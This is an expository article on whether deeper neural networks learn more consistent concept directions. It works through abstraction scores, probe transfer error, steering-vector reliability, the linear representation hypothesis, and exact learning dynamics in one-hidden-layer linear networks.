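# Does network depth make concept directions more consistent? Evidence from linear networks and trained models

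## The question and the background it needs

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It turns each input into a list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. For example, the inputs might be pictures of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average list for red circles from the average list for red squares gives an arrow from "circle" to "square" among red objects. This arrow is a concept direction for shape, measured in the context "red". The same subtraction among blue objects gives a second arrow, and the question is whether the two point the same way.

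The difference between a network's codes for squares and circles need not point in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, the first for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and the second for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). "Square minus circle" is then (2, 0) for both red and blue objects. Suppose another network uses four numbers, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and sets the number for the picture's class to 1 and the rest to 0. "Square minus circle" is then (1, −1, 0, 0) for red objects and (0, 0, 1, −1) for blue ones, and these two directions are perpendicular. Both codes still separate squares from circles perfectly. In the second, a weighted sum with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 1 for every square and −1 for every circle. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy on the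 task which kind of code a network has learnt.

Neuroscientists call a code of the first kind abstract. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) took the directions that encode one task rule in different contexts and computed the cosine of the angle between them, both in human brain scans and in artificial networks. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use the same quantity, which they call the abstraction score, in the preprint *How are linear representations learned?*. It is much less clear whether deeper networks score higher and, if they do, why.

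### Layers, weights and training

A network's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The first weight matrix, a table of adjustable numbers, turns this list into a new one in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. Most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list is the activity of the first hidden layer, which is also the network's representation of the input at that layer. Another weight matrix acts on this list to give the second hidden layer, and so on, until the last matrix, the readout, produces the output.

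A training program sets the network's weights. The person training the network supplies a target for each training input, which is the output the network should give. The program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it fastest, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent. The targets specify only the output, and no step rewards parallel arrows in the hidden layers. If parallel arrows appear there, they must come from the data, the targets, the architecture or the course of training.

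### Who needs the arrows to be parallel

To find out what a model represents, researchers often train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a concept from the model's internal activity. A probe can fail in contexts it was not trained on. In the four-number code above, a shape probe built only from red objects has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). It gives every blue object a score of exactly zero, so it does no better than chance at telling their shapes apart. In the two-number code, a shape probe built only from red objects also works on blue ones without adjustment.

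Steering depends on the same property. To steer a language model, an engineer computes a concept direction and adds it to the model's activity as it writes, hoping to get more of the concept in the text. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test samples, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This happened less often, and the average effect was larger, on datasets where the individual differences in activity between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions. This is a correlation, found with one steering method in one fairly old model, but it is what one would expect if an averaged direction works only when the individual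 differences point in roughly the same direction.

More recent measurements suggest that such agreement can't be assumed. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models. For each concept, they picked eight neutral texts and computed, for each text, the direction in the model's activity that would most increase the probability of words tied to the concept. In early layers, the directions for one concept were nearly perpendicular across texts. They were closer together in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2. A direction computed on a different text kept at most 40% of the alignment that the text's own best direction had.

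Shafran and Geva define a direction by its effect on the output at one position in one text, whereas the abstraction score compares differences between class averages. Their directions therefore differ slightly from the arrows in the red and blue example. A model could have parallel class differences even if changing its output took a different push in each text, because the later layers respond differently from text to text. So the figure of 0.2 is not an abstraction score, and it does not show whether language models have abstract representations.

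### The older meaning of "abstract"

The belief that depth brings abstraction is older than this work. In *Representation Learning*, a widely read review, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that deep networks matter because later layers can re-use what earlier layers compute, and because depth can lead to more and more abstract features at higher layers. They called a feature abstract if it stays the same under most local changes of the input and is built from less abstract features. For example, a square detector that combines the outputs of edge and corner detectors, and still fires when the square moves a little, would be abstract in this sense.

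A code built from such detectors can still fail the test of parallel arrows. Each number in the four-number code could come from a detector that is assembled from simpler detectors for edges and colours and is little affected by shifts and changes of size. These features would be abstract by the 2012 standard, but the two shape arrows would still be perpendicular and the abstraction score would still be 0. Conversely, the first number of the two-number code could change every time a square moves by a pixel, and the score would still be 1 as long as those changes average out within each class.

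The two senses overlap in one case. If a representation ignores colour altogether, the red and blue shape arrows are identical. That representation is consistent because it discards colour, whereas the two-number code is consistent and keeps colour. Bengio and colleagues separated invariance from disentangling, which means pulling apart the separate causes of variation in the data while losing as little information as possible. Parallel concept directions seem closer to disentangling, though the review did not define disentangling as an angle.

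A chain of linear steps is itself a linear step, so the review concluded that linear features "cannot be stacked to form deeper, more abstract representations". The 2026 preprint nevertheless derives an effect of depth on abstraction in purely linear networks. It can do so because it defines abstraction differently and examines how training affects the hidden layers.

### What a linear network can and cannot show

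A linear network has no nonlinear function, so each layer is a weighted sum of the one before. With one hidden layer, it multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂, which gives the output W₂W₁x. A network with no hidden layer can give the same output using the single matrix W = W₂W₁, and any longer chain of matrices can be replaced by one matrix in the same way. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) write in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that depth adds nothing to what a linear network can express, but it changes how the network learns.

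The smallest possible case is enough to see how. Let the input and the output be single numbers, and let the task be to multiply by s. A network with no hidden layer has one weight w, and gradient descent moves it at a speed proportional to the remaining error, s − w. Now put one hidden unit in the middle, so that the network multiplies first by a and then by b. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, give the equations for this case:

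τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time and τ is a constant that sets the pace. The speed of each weight now contains the other weight as a factor. When both start out tiny, both crawl, and as they grow they speed each other up. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab then obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which describes an S-shaped curve: a long flat stretch, a quick rise, and a levelling off at s. The single weight w has no flat stretch. It moves fastest at the start and slows down as it closes in on s.

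Real data contain many such relations at once. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and the starting weights are small, the relation between inputs and targets splits into independent patterns, each of which follows the equation with its own strength s. Saxe and colleagues (2019) used the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A strong pattern separates the animals from the plants, and a weaker one separates the bird from the fish.

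For example, consider a network that learns two patterns, one of strength 3 and one of strength 1, both starting at 0.001, with time measured in units of τ. Without a hidden layer, both patterns are half learnt at time 0.69, and at time 2 the network has learnt about 86% of each. With one hidden layer, the strong pattern is half learnt at time 1.33 and the weak one only at 3.45. At time 2, this network has learnt 98% of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. Both networks end with the same function, but the deeper one goes through a long period in which it has learnt almost only the strong pattern.

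The two networks still differ internally after training. Saxe and colleagues show that when the starting weights are small, the hidden layer carries each pattern at the square root of its strength in the whole map. Patterns with strengths 3 and 1 therefore appear in the hidden layer in a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Other linear networks could compute the same function but divide the amplification differently between their layers, which would give their hidden representations different proportions. Concept directions are made of these patterns, so changing the proportions can change the angle between the red arrow and the blue arrow even if the network computes the same function.

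Linear networks are useful for studying depth because they separate two of its effects. Adding layers to an ordinary network lets it compute new functions and also changes how it learns. In a linear network, extra layers change only how it learns, provided the hidden layers are wide enough not to restrict the functions it can compute. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of learning in networks with nonlinear units, describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning dynamics specifically.

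Linear networks do badly on hard real-world problems, and results about them may not hold for the networks people use. Saxe and colleagues found some early encouragement in their 2013 paper, where a network with smooth nonlinear units followed the linear curves fairly well on one task, but they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

### Two questions under one word

"Do deeper layers give more abstract directions?" can be read in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can be about layer position, meaning whether the red and blue arrows come closer together from the input towards the output of a single trained network. It can also be about network depth, meaning whether a network with eight hidden layers ends up with a higher abstraction score than one with four hidden layers trained on the same data.

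An effect of layer position does not imply an effect of network depth. Suppose the score climbs from 0.2 in the first hidden layer to 0.9 in the last, both in the network with four hidden layers and, in smaller steps, in the network with eight. Later layers are more abstract in both networks, but the four extra layers have not raised the final score. Alternatively, the score might be 0.6 in every layer of the shallower network and 0.9 in every layer of the deeper one, in which case depth helps a great deal and layer position makes no difference. The old claim of Bengio and colleagues about higher layers concerns position, as does the rise across layers that Shafran and Geva measured.

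Large language models may be close to the case where a deeper network takes smaller steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from every layer of a shallower Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, independently trained one. They found the best fits between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, and concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

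This is a good reason to distrust any inference from layer position to network depth, but it does not show that network depth has no effect on concept directions. A linear map keeps parallel arrows parallel but can change the angle between arrows that aren't parallel. Two layers could therefore match perfectly under such a map and still have abstraction scores of 0.3 and 0.8.

Yang and colleagues treat the two questions separately, with an equation and an experiment for each. On network depth, they prove that in a fully trained deep linear network, the abstraction score of the final hidden layer rises with each added hidden layer if the training targets are more abstract than the inputs. The derivation also assumes that all the hidden layers contribute equally to amplification.

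Targets have their own concept directions, which can differ even when the pictures are the same. If an engineer trains the network to report shape and colour as two separate numbers, the target is the two-number code, which has an abstraction score of 1. If she trains it to name one of four classes, the target is the four-number code, which has a score of 0.

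## How the consistency of a concept direction is measured

An abstraction score comes from four class averages, whether it belongs to the inputs, the targets or a hidden layer. Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let μ(s, c) be the average of a class. The two shape arrows are

u_red = μ(1, 1) − μ(−1, 1)

u_blue = μ(1, −1) − μ(−1, −1)

and the abstraction score for shape is their cosine:

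α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Because the formula divides by the lengths, α stays the same if all of a network's activity doubles, or if only the gap between blue squares and blue circles doubles. Colour has its own score, which compares the arrow from blue to red for squares with the one for circles.

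### Signal and interaction

A cosine by itself gives little idea of how training could raise or lower it. It helps to split the representation into parts that training can strengthen separately. Any rule r that assigns a list of numbers to each of the four classes has the form

r(s, c) = r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + sc·r_SC

This always works because the rule supplies four lists and the right-hand side has four lists to match them with. r_S is the sum of the lists for the two kinds of square minus the sum of those for the two kinds of circle, all divided by four. r_SC is the sum of the lists for red squares and blue circles minus the sum of those for red circles and blue squares, also divided by four. The product sc is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two classes, a grouping known as exclusive or.

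Now fix the colour and subtract circle from square. The terms r₀ and c·r_C are the same for both shapes, so they drop out:

r(1, c) − r(−1, c) = 2r_S + 2c·r_SC

The part 2r_S is the signal mode, which is the same for red and blue objects. The part 2c·r_SC is the interaction mode, which changes sign with the colour. In the four-number code from the background section, r_S is (1, −1, 1, −1)/4 and r_SC is (1, −1, −1, 1)/4. The red arrow is therefore 2(r_S + r_SC) = (1, −1, 0, 0), and the blue arrow is 2(r_S − r_SC) = (0, 0, 1, −1).

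With u_red = 2(r_S + r_SC) and u_blue = 2(r_S − r_SC), the inner product of the two arrows is 4(‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²). Their squared lengths are 4(‖r_S‖² + ‖r_SC‖² ± 2 r_S · r_SC), with the plus sign for red. If r_S and r_SC are perpendicular, the last term vanishes, both arrows have the same length, and

α = (‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²) / (‖r_S‖² + ‖r_SC‖²) = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν = ‖r_SC‖² / ‖r_S‖² is the interaction ratio. The strength of a mode here means its squared length.

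The formula assumes that the two modes are perpendicular, which is equivalent to the two arrows being equally long, as the squared lengths show. Suppose the red arrow is (2, 0) and the blue one is (1, 0). They point the same way, so the cosine is 1. But r_S is (0.75, 0) and r_SC is (0.25, 0), so ν = 1/9 and the formula gives 0.8. When shapes are easier to tell apart in one colour than in the other, it is safer to compute the cosine directly.

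If ν = 0, there is no interaction mode and α = 1, as in the two-number code. If ν = 1, the modes are equally strong and α = 0, as in the four-number code. If a network keeps only colour and the exclusive-or grouping, it describes each object by the two numbers (c, sc). Its signal mode is zero, so ν is infinite, and α = −1 because "square minus circle" is (0, 2) among red objects and (0, −2) among blue ones.

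Yang and colleagues use intermediate values of ν and α in one simulation, where the inputs have a shape component of length 1, a colour component of length 0.7 and an interaction component of length 0.6, all perpendicular, plus random noise. Ignoring the noise, ν is 0.36 and α is 0.47 for shape. For colour, ν is 0.73 and α is 0.15, because the colour component is shorter while the interaction component is the same. A single representation can therefore be much more abstract for one concept than for another.

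A cosine uses only inner products, so α can be computed from a representation's kernel alone, the table of inner products between all pairs of examples. Yang and colleagues can therefore describe inputs, hidden layers and targets by their kernels. They assume that each kernel has a symmetry, in which the inner product of two different examples depends only on whether they have the same shape and whether they have the same colour. This makes r₀, r_S, r_C and r_SC all perpendicular to one another, which is more than the formula for α needs. The input kernel has an interaction ratio ν_X and a score α_X, and the target kernel has ν_Y and α_Y. In the simulation just described, the target for each example is the list (s, c, 0.3sc), so ν_Y is 0.09 and α_Y is 0.83.

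### From the angle to a probe's mistakes

Suppose an engineer has labelled only red objects and wants a shape probe that also works on blue ones. She uses the red arrow, scaled to length 1, as the probe. To score a blue object, she subtracts the midpoint between the two blue class averages from the object's representation, then takes the inner product of the result with the probe.

After this subtraction, blue squares average u_blue/2 and blue circles average −u_blue/2. The inner product of u_blue with the probe is (u_red · u_blue)/‖u_red‖, which equals α‖u_blue‖. So the squares' scores centre on α‖u_blue‖/2 and the circles' scores on −α‖u_blue‖/2. If the scores scatter around these centres in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probe gets a blue square wrong whenever its score falls below zero. The chance of that, and by symmetry the chance of getting a blue circle wrong, is

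error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If ‖u_blue‖/2σ = 2, the probe's error is 2.3% at α = 1, about 6% at α = 0.78, and about 12% at α = 0.58. At α = 0 the probe does no better than chance, and at α = −1 it is wrong 98% of the time. If the classes overlap more, so that ‖u_blue‖/2σ = 1, the errors at 0.78 and 0.58 rise to 22% and 28%. Raising α from 0.58 to 0.78 therefore halves the error in the first case but reduces it by only about a fifth in the second. Yang and colleagues compared the formula with the measured error of a shape probe in a deep nonlinear network trained on synthetic data, and the two agreed well.

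Subtracting the blue midpoint matters because colour can move the representation along the shape arrow. Suppose a network keeps only the number s + 3c. Red squares and circles get 4 and 2, blue squares and circles get −2 and −4, and α = 1. A probe that learnt its threshold from red objects puts it at 3 and classifies every blue object as a circle. If r_C is perpendicular to both r_S and r_SC, as Yang and colleagues assume, colour does not change the scores and the red threshold also works for blue objects.

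### Neighbouring measures

Researchers also use several other measures of how well organized a representation is, and some of them can disagree sharply with α. The table shows the results of three of them on small codes without noise. The text below the table explains the parallelism score, which neuroscientists use.

| Numbers the network keeps | α for shape | Parallelism score | Can one linear probe separate all squares from all circles? | Error on blue objects of a probe and threshold learnt from red ones |
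|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, c | 1 | 1 | yes | 0% |
| one number per class | 0 | 0 | yes | 50% |
| s, sc | 0 | 1 | yes | 50% |
| c, sc | −1 | −1 | no | 100% |
| s + 3c | 1 | 1 | no | 50% |

Decodability is how accurately a linear probe can read the concept when it trains on examples from every context. It can be high while α is low, as in the four-number code and in some recordings from real brains. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that had learnt two sets of rules for responding to four images. The rules switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to work out which set was in force. Just after an image appeared, a linear decoder could read the current rule set from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy. When the researchers trained the decoder on some kinds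 of trial and tested it on others, it did no better than chance in that area.

Learning can also change one measure without the other. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the accuracy of ordinary shape decoding did not change as the animals learnt, but a decoder trained on one set of stimuli and tested on another became more accurate. The correlation between neurons' shape preferences in the two sets also rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

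Bernardi and colleagues use the term cross-condition generalization for a decoder's accuracy on kinds of trial it did not train on, averaged over every way of dividing the conditions between training and testing. The formula for probe error predicts this quantity, except that the average includes more divisions than "train on red, test on blue". They also report that cross-condition generalization was lower on trials the monkeys got wrong, whereas ordinary decoding accuracy was not significantly lower. The difference between the measures may be smaller than the significance tests suggest, because the average drops in the two prefrontal areas were similar for both measures (0.069 against 0.063, and 0.065 against 0.053) and the estimates for ordinary decoding were much noisier. The result may therefore be only weak evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour.

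Like α, the parallelism score is a cosine between two arrows, and Yang and colleagues treat the two measures as equivalent. They can differ because Bernardi and colleagues compute the cosine for every way of pairing the conditions and keep the highest value. For shape, one pairing matches red squares with red circles and blue squares with blue circles, which gives α. The other matches red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles. Its arrows are 2r_S + 2r_C and 2r_S − 2r_C, so they contain the colour component instead of the interaction. In the code (s, sc), which has no colour component, these arrows are identical, so the parallelism score is 1 although α is 0. If r_C is at least as strong as r_SC and the components are perpendicular, the same-colour pairing gives the highest cosine and the two scores agree.

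A representation is factorized if different concepts, such as shape and colour, occupy perpendicular directions or subspaces. Neuroscientists have also measured this property in visual cortex. The code s·(1, 0) + c·(1, 1) has α = 1 for both concepts but is not factorized, because its shape and colour directions are 45 degrees apart. The code with one number per class has perpendicular r_S and r_C, but its α is 0.

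Yang and colleagues call the interaction mode "noise" because it lowers α, but without this mode, as in a perfectly factorized code, no linear readout can separate red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Bernardi and colleagues found that the monkeys' neurons allowed such separations. Just after an image appeared, a linear decoder averaged about 88% accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into two equal groups, well above the accuracy in simulated factorized codes with the same cross-condition generalization. A small amount of interaction lowers α only slightly, to 0.82 when ν = 0.1.

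### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent high-level concepts as directions. In the classic example, the difference between a model's vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) gives a precise definition for any number of binary concepts. A concept has a linear representation if changing it while holding the others fixed always changes the representation by a positive multiple of the same vector v, for every combination of the other concepts. The positive multiples of v form its positive cone.

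For two concepts, this condition is equivalent to α = 1, because the squared distance between the tips of u_red and u_blue, after both are scaled to length 1, is 2(1 − α). The word "positive" excludes α = −1, where the arrows lie on one line but point in opposite directions. The arrows can differ in length, so (2, 0) and (1, 0) satisfy the condition. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine α tends to 1 in a simplified version of language-model training, and Yang and colleagues use α to track how far a network is from α = 1.

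Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One claim is that changing a concept shifts the representation by a constant vector. Another is that a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates can recover the concept. The shift and the weights have the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If every shift v becomes Av for some invertible matrix A, the weights must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose to keep the readout the same. The score α compares shifts with shifts, but the formula for probe error uses the shift u_red as weights.

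### A cosine depends on the units

This difference leads to a serious objection, which is that α can change even when the network's outputs don't. For example, if the shape arrows in a hidden layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), α is 0. Multiplying the first hidden unit's activity by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the arrows become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and α rises to 0.8. In a linear network, the hidden activity can be multiplied by any invertible matrix, as long as the next layer undoes it. This can give two arrows that aren't on one line almost any angle.

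Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity that varies in this way is not a property of the function a model computes, though they accept that it is a fact about the particular network that training produced. They write that researchers who want to claim anything more general must show that the quantity is stable across random seeds and training runs. This seems the right standard for the question about depth, because that question is about what training tends to produce. A theory that predicts α from the data, the targets and the number of layers has to assume that gradient descent selects one way of dividing the computation among the layers.

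A score of exactly 1 does not depend on the choice of inner product, because linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Scores below 1 can change with the inner product, and most measured scores are below 1.

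Some researchers would therefore replace the ordinary inner product. A language model turns the text so far into one vector, takes its inner product with a vector for each possible next word, and computes probabilities from the results. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the text vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves every probability unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch use this freedom to define a "causal inner product", which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Yao and colleagues report that Golechha and colleagues object to this, arguing that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway and that the rescaling itself can produce right angles. If so, perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that the model has learnt a conceptual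 structure.

That objection matters less when α is high. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a score of 0.8 is very unlikely to arise by chance if activity spreads evenly over the dimensions. Jiang and colleagues also partly defend the ordinary inner product. They agree that the training objective gives no reason to prefer it, but argue that gradient descent can still make independent concepts almost perpendicular under it.

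The choice between the ordinary and the rescaled cosine can also depend on the purpose of the measurement. The formula for probe error used the difference between class averages as the probe. A better linear probe gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. If the matrix Σ that describes this variation is the same for red and blue objects, the best linear probe for red objects is Σ⁻¹u_red. Repeating the derivation with this probe gives the same error formula, but with every length and angle computed after rescaling the space so that the variation is equal in all directions. So the ordinary cosine should be used to predict how a difference-of-averages probe transfers, and the rescaled cosine to predict how the better probe does. The two cosines can rank a pair of networks differently, so a study of depth would be more convincing if it reported both.

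### What four averages leave out

Class averages don't show how much the examples within a class differ. Yang and colleagues represent this variation as a separate mode in the kernel. It averages to zero within each class, so it doesn't affect α, but it does affect a probe through σ. Similarly, a steering vector might work for the average text but fail on many individual texts, which is close to what Braun and colleagues found in Llama 2.

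With few examples, the variation also biases the measured score. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the true red and blue arrows are identical, with squared length 16σ². If a researcher averages 125 examples per class, the noise left in each arrow has an expected squared length of 2 × 1,000 × σ²/125, which is also 16σ². The noise in the two arrows is independent, so on average it doesn't change their inner product. But it doubles their squared lengths, so the measured α is about 0.5 instead of 1. With 1,250 examples per class, it is about 0.91. A deeper network could therefore appear more abstract in a small sample only because it had less noise.

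Measuring consistency with only two binary concepts can also miss inconsistency across a third. Adding texture, for example, gives the expansion a term for the interaction of shape with texture. If each class contains both textures equally often, this term vanishes from the four averages. The shape arrow could then be identical for red and blue objects but point opposite ways for striped and plain ones. The definition of Jiang and colleagues would detect this because it covers every combination, but with m binary concepts it requires checking 2^(m−1) contexts. Yang and colleagues defend using two concepts by citing Wang, Johnston and Fusi, whose proof of perfect abstraction at the best solution holds for any number of concepts. That proof offers some reassurance about networks that end at α = 1, but less about networks that stop at 0.6.

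A high score also doesn't show that the shared direction represents shape. If squares are larger than circles in both colours, the two arrows share a size component, which can raise α even when their shape components point in different directions. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in image classifiers in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained linear probes to distinguish examples of a concept from other images, and found that the resulting vector can also represent other concepts. In a skin-cancer task, the choice of comparison images could substantially change a vector's meaning. Balancing the four classes for size would fix the problem in the squares and circles example, but researchers can only balance properties they have thought of.

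Some concepts may have no single direction. Yao and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and use both dimensions of the circle when computing with them. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the arrow from Monday to Tuesday and the arrow from Thursday to Friday are about 154 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.90. "One day later" would then score as badly as a concept whose direction nearly reverses with context, even though the same rotation takes each day to the next.

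## What a linear network with one hidden layer learns

A network with one hidden layer is the baseline for judging what extra layers add. Yang and colleagues solve this case exactly under two assumptions. They find that the abstraction score's final value depends only on the inputs and the targets, but that the score can stay close to 1 for a very long time before reaching it.

### The loss and the two assumptions

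The network learns by reducing the loss

½‖W_r Z − Y‖² + (1/2γ)‖W_r‖²

where W_r is the readout, Z holds the hidden activity for every training example, Y holds the targets, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the error. The second is a penalty on large readout weights, which is weak when γ is large. There is no penalty on the first weight matrix, W, because α stays the same when all the hidden activity grows or shrinks by the same factor.

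Larger hidden activity lets smaller readout weights produce the same output, which lowers the penalty. So the hidden activity keeps growing as long as training continues. The final α in this theory is a limit that the network approaches but never reaches.

W and W_r normally change together, and the speed of each depends on the other. The first assumption simplifies this by treating the readout as always optimal for the current hidden activity, as if it learnt infinitely faster than W. Some earlier theories kept the readout fixed instead, which Yang and colleagues consider less realistic.

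They tested the assumption on the synthetic shapes and colours from the previous section, using a network with four hidden units and 12 random seeds. In one version, the program set the readout to its optimum at each of 800 steps. In the other, the readout started at zero and learnt at the same rate as W. The optimal-readout version reduced its loss faster at first, and its abstraction score had an early peak that set it apart from ordinary training. Later in training, the two versions had similar losses and scores. The authors conclude that the assumption is a useful approximation for later learning but does not accurately describe the first steps. This is a weakness because an early peak is one of the theory's main predictions.

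The second assumption is the symmetry described in the previous section, which treats the two values of each concept alike. It gives the input, hidden and target kernels the same five modes: the overall mean, shape, colour, their interaction, and variation within classes. Each mode grows independently, so the same equation describes each one.

Real data will rarely fit these assumptions. If shapes are easier to tell apart in one colour than in the other, the signal and interaction modes affect each other's growth. The starting weights are less of a problem. If they are random and the hidden layer is wide, the hidden kernel starts as roughly a scaled copy of the input kernel, so its interaction ratio starts near ν_X.

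### How one mode grows

Let x, λ and y be the strengths of one mode in the input, hidden and target kernels. The growth equation is easiest to derive by treating the mode as a tiny network of its own, with input √x, one weight w, hidden activity h = w√x and target √y, so that λ = h². Setting the readout r to its optimum gives

r = γh√y / (1 + γλ)

and leaves an error of √y − rh = √y / (1 + γλ). Gradient descent changes w at a speed equal to the error times the readout times the input. Multiplying by √x turns this into the speed of h, and multiplying by 2h turns that into the speed of λ:

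dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

The strength x appears because a stronger input changes w faster and increases the effect of each change in w on the hidden layer. The strength y appears because a larger target produces a larger error and a larger readout.

The factor λ appears because the error reaches W only through the readout, and the readout for a mode is tiny while the hidden layer barely represents that mode. Each mode therefore grows in proportion to its size, and a mode that starts at exactly zero stays there. One factor of 1 + γλ in the denominator comes from the shrinking error, and the other comes from the readout, which gets smaller again once the hidden activity is large.

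In each mode, the network's output contains a fraction γλ/(1 + γλ) of the target. This fraction is 50% when γλ = 1 and 90% when γλ = 9.

While γλ is much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the mode grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. When γλ is much larger than 1, the equation becomes dλ/dt ≈ 2xy/(γλ). Multiplying both sides by λ and integrating gives λ²/2 ≈ 2xyt/γ, so

λ ≈ 2√(xyt/γ)

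and the mode grows only as the square root of time. The exact solution covers both stages. With g = γλ, it is

g²/2 + 2g + ln g = 2γxyt + constant

where the logarithm dominates early in training and the square dominates late.

### Where the score ends up

The interaction ratio of the hidden layer is λ for the interaction mode divided by λ for the signal mode. Late in training, the time t and the penalty γ cancel from this ratio, and the starting strengths no longer matter. What remains is √(ν_Xν_Y), so the terminal abstraction is

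α∞ = (1 − √(ν_Xν_Y)) / (1 + √(ν_Xν_Y))

The hidden layer's interaction ratio is the geometric mean of the ratios for the inputs and the targets, so its score always lies between theirs. For example, if ν_X = 0.39 and ν_Y = 0.08, the inputs have a score of 0.44 and the targets 0.85. The hidden layer's ratio is then √(0.39 × 0.08) ≈ 0.177, and its score is α∞ = 0.823/1.177 ≈ 0.70.

If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, the product is zero and α∞ = 1. The targets contain no interaction when the network outputs shape and colour as two separate numbers. If the same network instead classified inputs into four classes, ν_Y would be 1 and α∞ would be 0.23, lower than the score of the raw inputs.

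### Why the score overshoots

During the exponential stage, each mode grows at a rate proportional to xy. In the example, the rate for the interaction mode is only 3% of the rate for the signal mode, so the interaction ratio falls rapidly and α rises. Once the network has learned most of the signal, the signal mode slows to square-root growth. The interaction mode is still small and growing exponentially, so it begins to catch up. The ratio rises back to 0.177, and α falls to 0.70.

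Yang and colleagues prove that whenever ν_Xν_Y lies between 0 and 1 and the score starts below its terminal value α∞, the score has exactly one peak and then stays above α∞ at every finite time.

The score α can fall very slowly after its peak. In one example, γλ starts at 0.001 for the signal mode and the interaction ratio starts at 0.39. One unit of time is the time a tiny signal mode takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. In a numerical solution of the growth equation, α starts at 0.44 and passes 0.95 after 3 units. The network has learnt half of the signal after 9 units, and α peaks at 0.9996 after 29. It drops below 0.95 only after about 270 units, and is still 0.79 at 1,000 units and 0.72 at 10,000.

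The score declines because the network is learning successfully. The targets in the example contain some interaction, and the network can reproduce it only if the hidden layer also contains it. When the score falls back to 0.95, the output contains 95% of the signal in the targets but only 35% of the interaction.

The peak depends strongly on the starting scale, as the same calculation shows for other starting strengths:

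| γλ of the signal mode at the start | Highest α during training | Time spent above 0.95, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 268 |
| 0.000001 | above 0.99999 | 520 |

When the starting weights are smaller, the signal mode has further to grow before it slows down, and the interaction mode hardly changes during that time. Yang and colleagues prove that the peak approaches 1 as the starting scale goes to zero, and α∞ as the scale becomes very large. Researchers call training from small weights "rich", because the hidden layer changes a lot, and training from large weights "lazy". Yang and colleagues also saw lower peaks with larger starting weights in small image networks.

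The score stays near 1 for a time that grows as log(1/scale), because the interaction mode must grow exponentially from its starting strength before it can lower the score. At a rate of 0.0312 per unit of time, it takes ln(1000)/0.0312, or about 221 units, to grow a thousandfold. The delay in the table is slightly longer, about 250 units for a thousandfold smaller start, because the signal mode also keeps growing and the interaction mode has to reach a higher level to lower the score. The delay is also longer when the data contain less interaction. With ν_Y = 0.01 instead of 0.08, the interaction mode would grow eight times more slowly.

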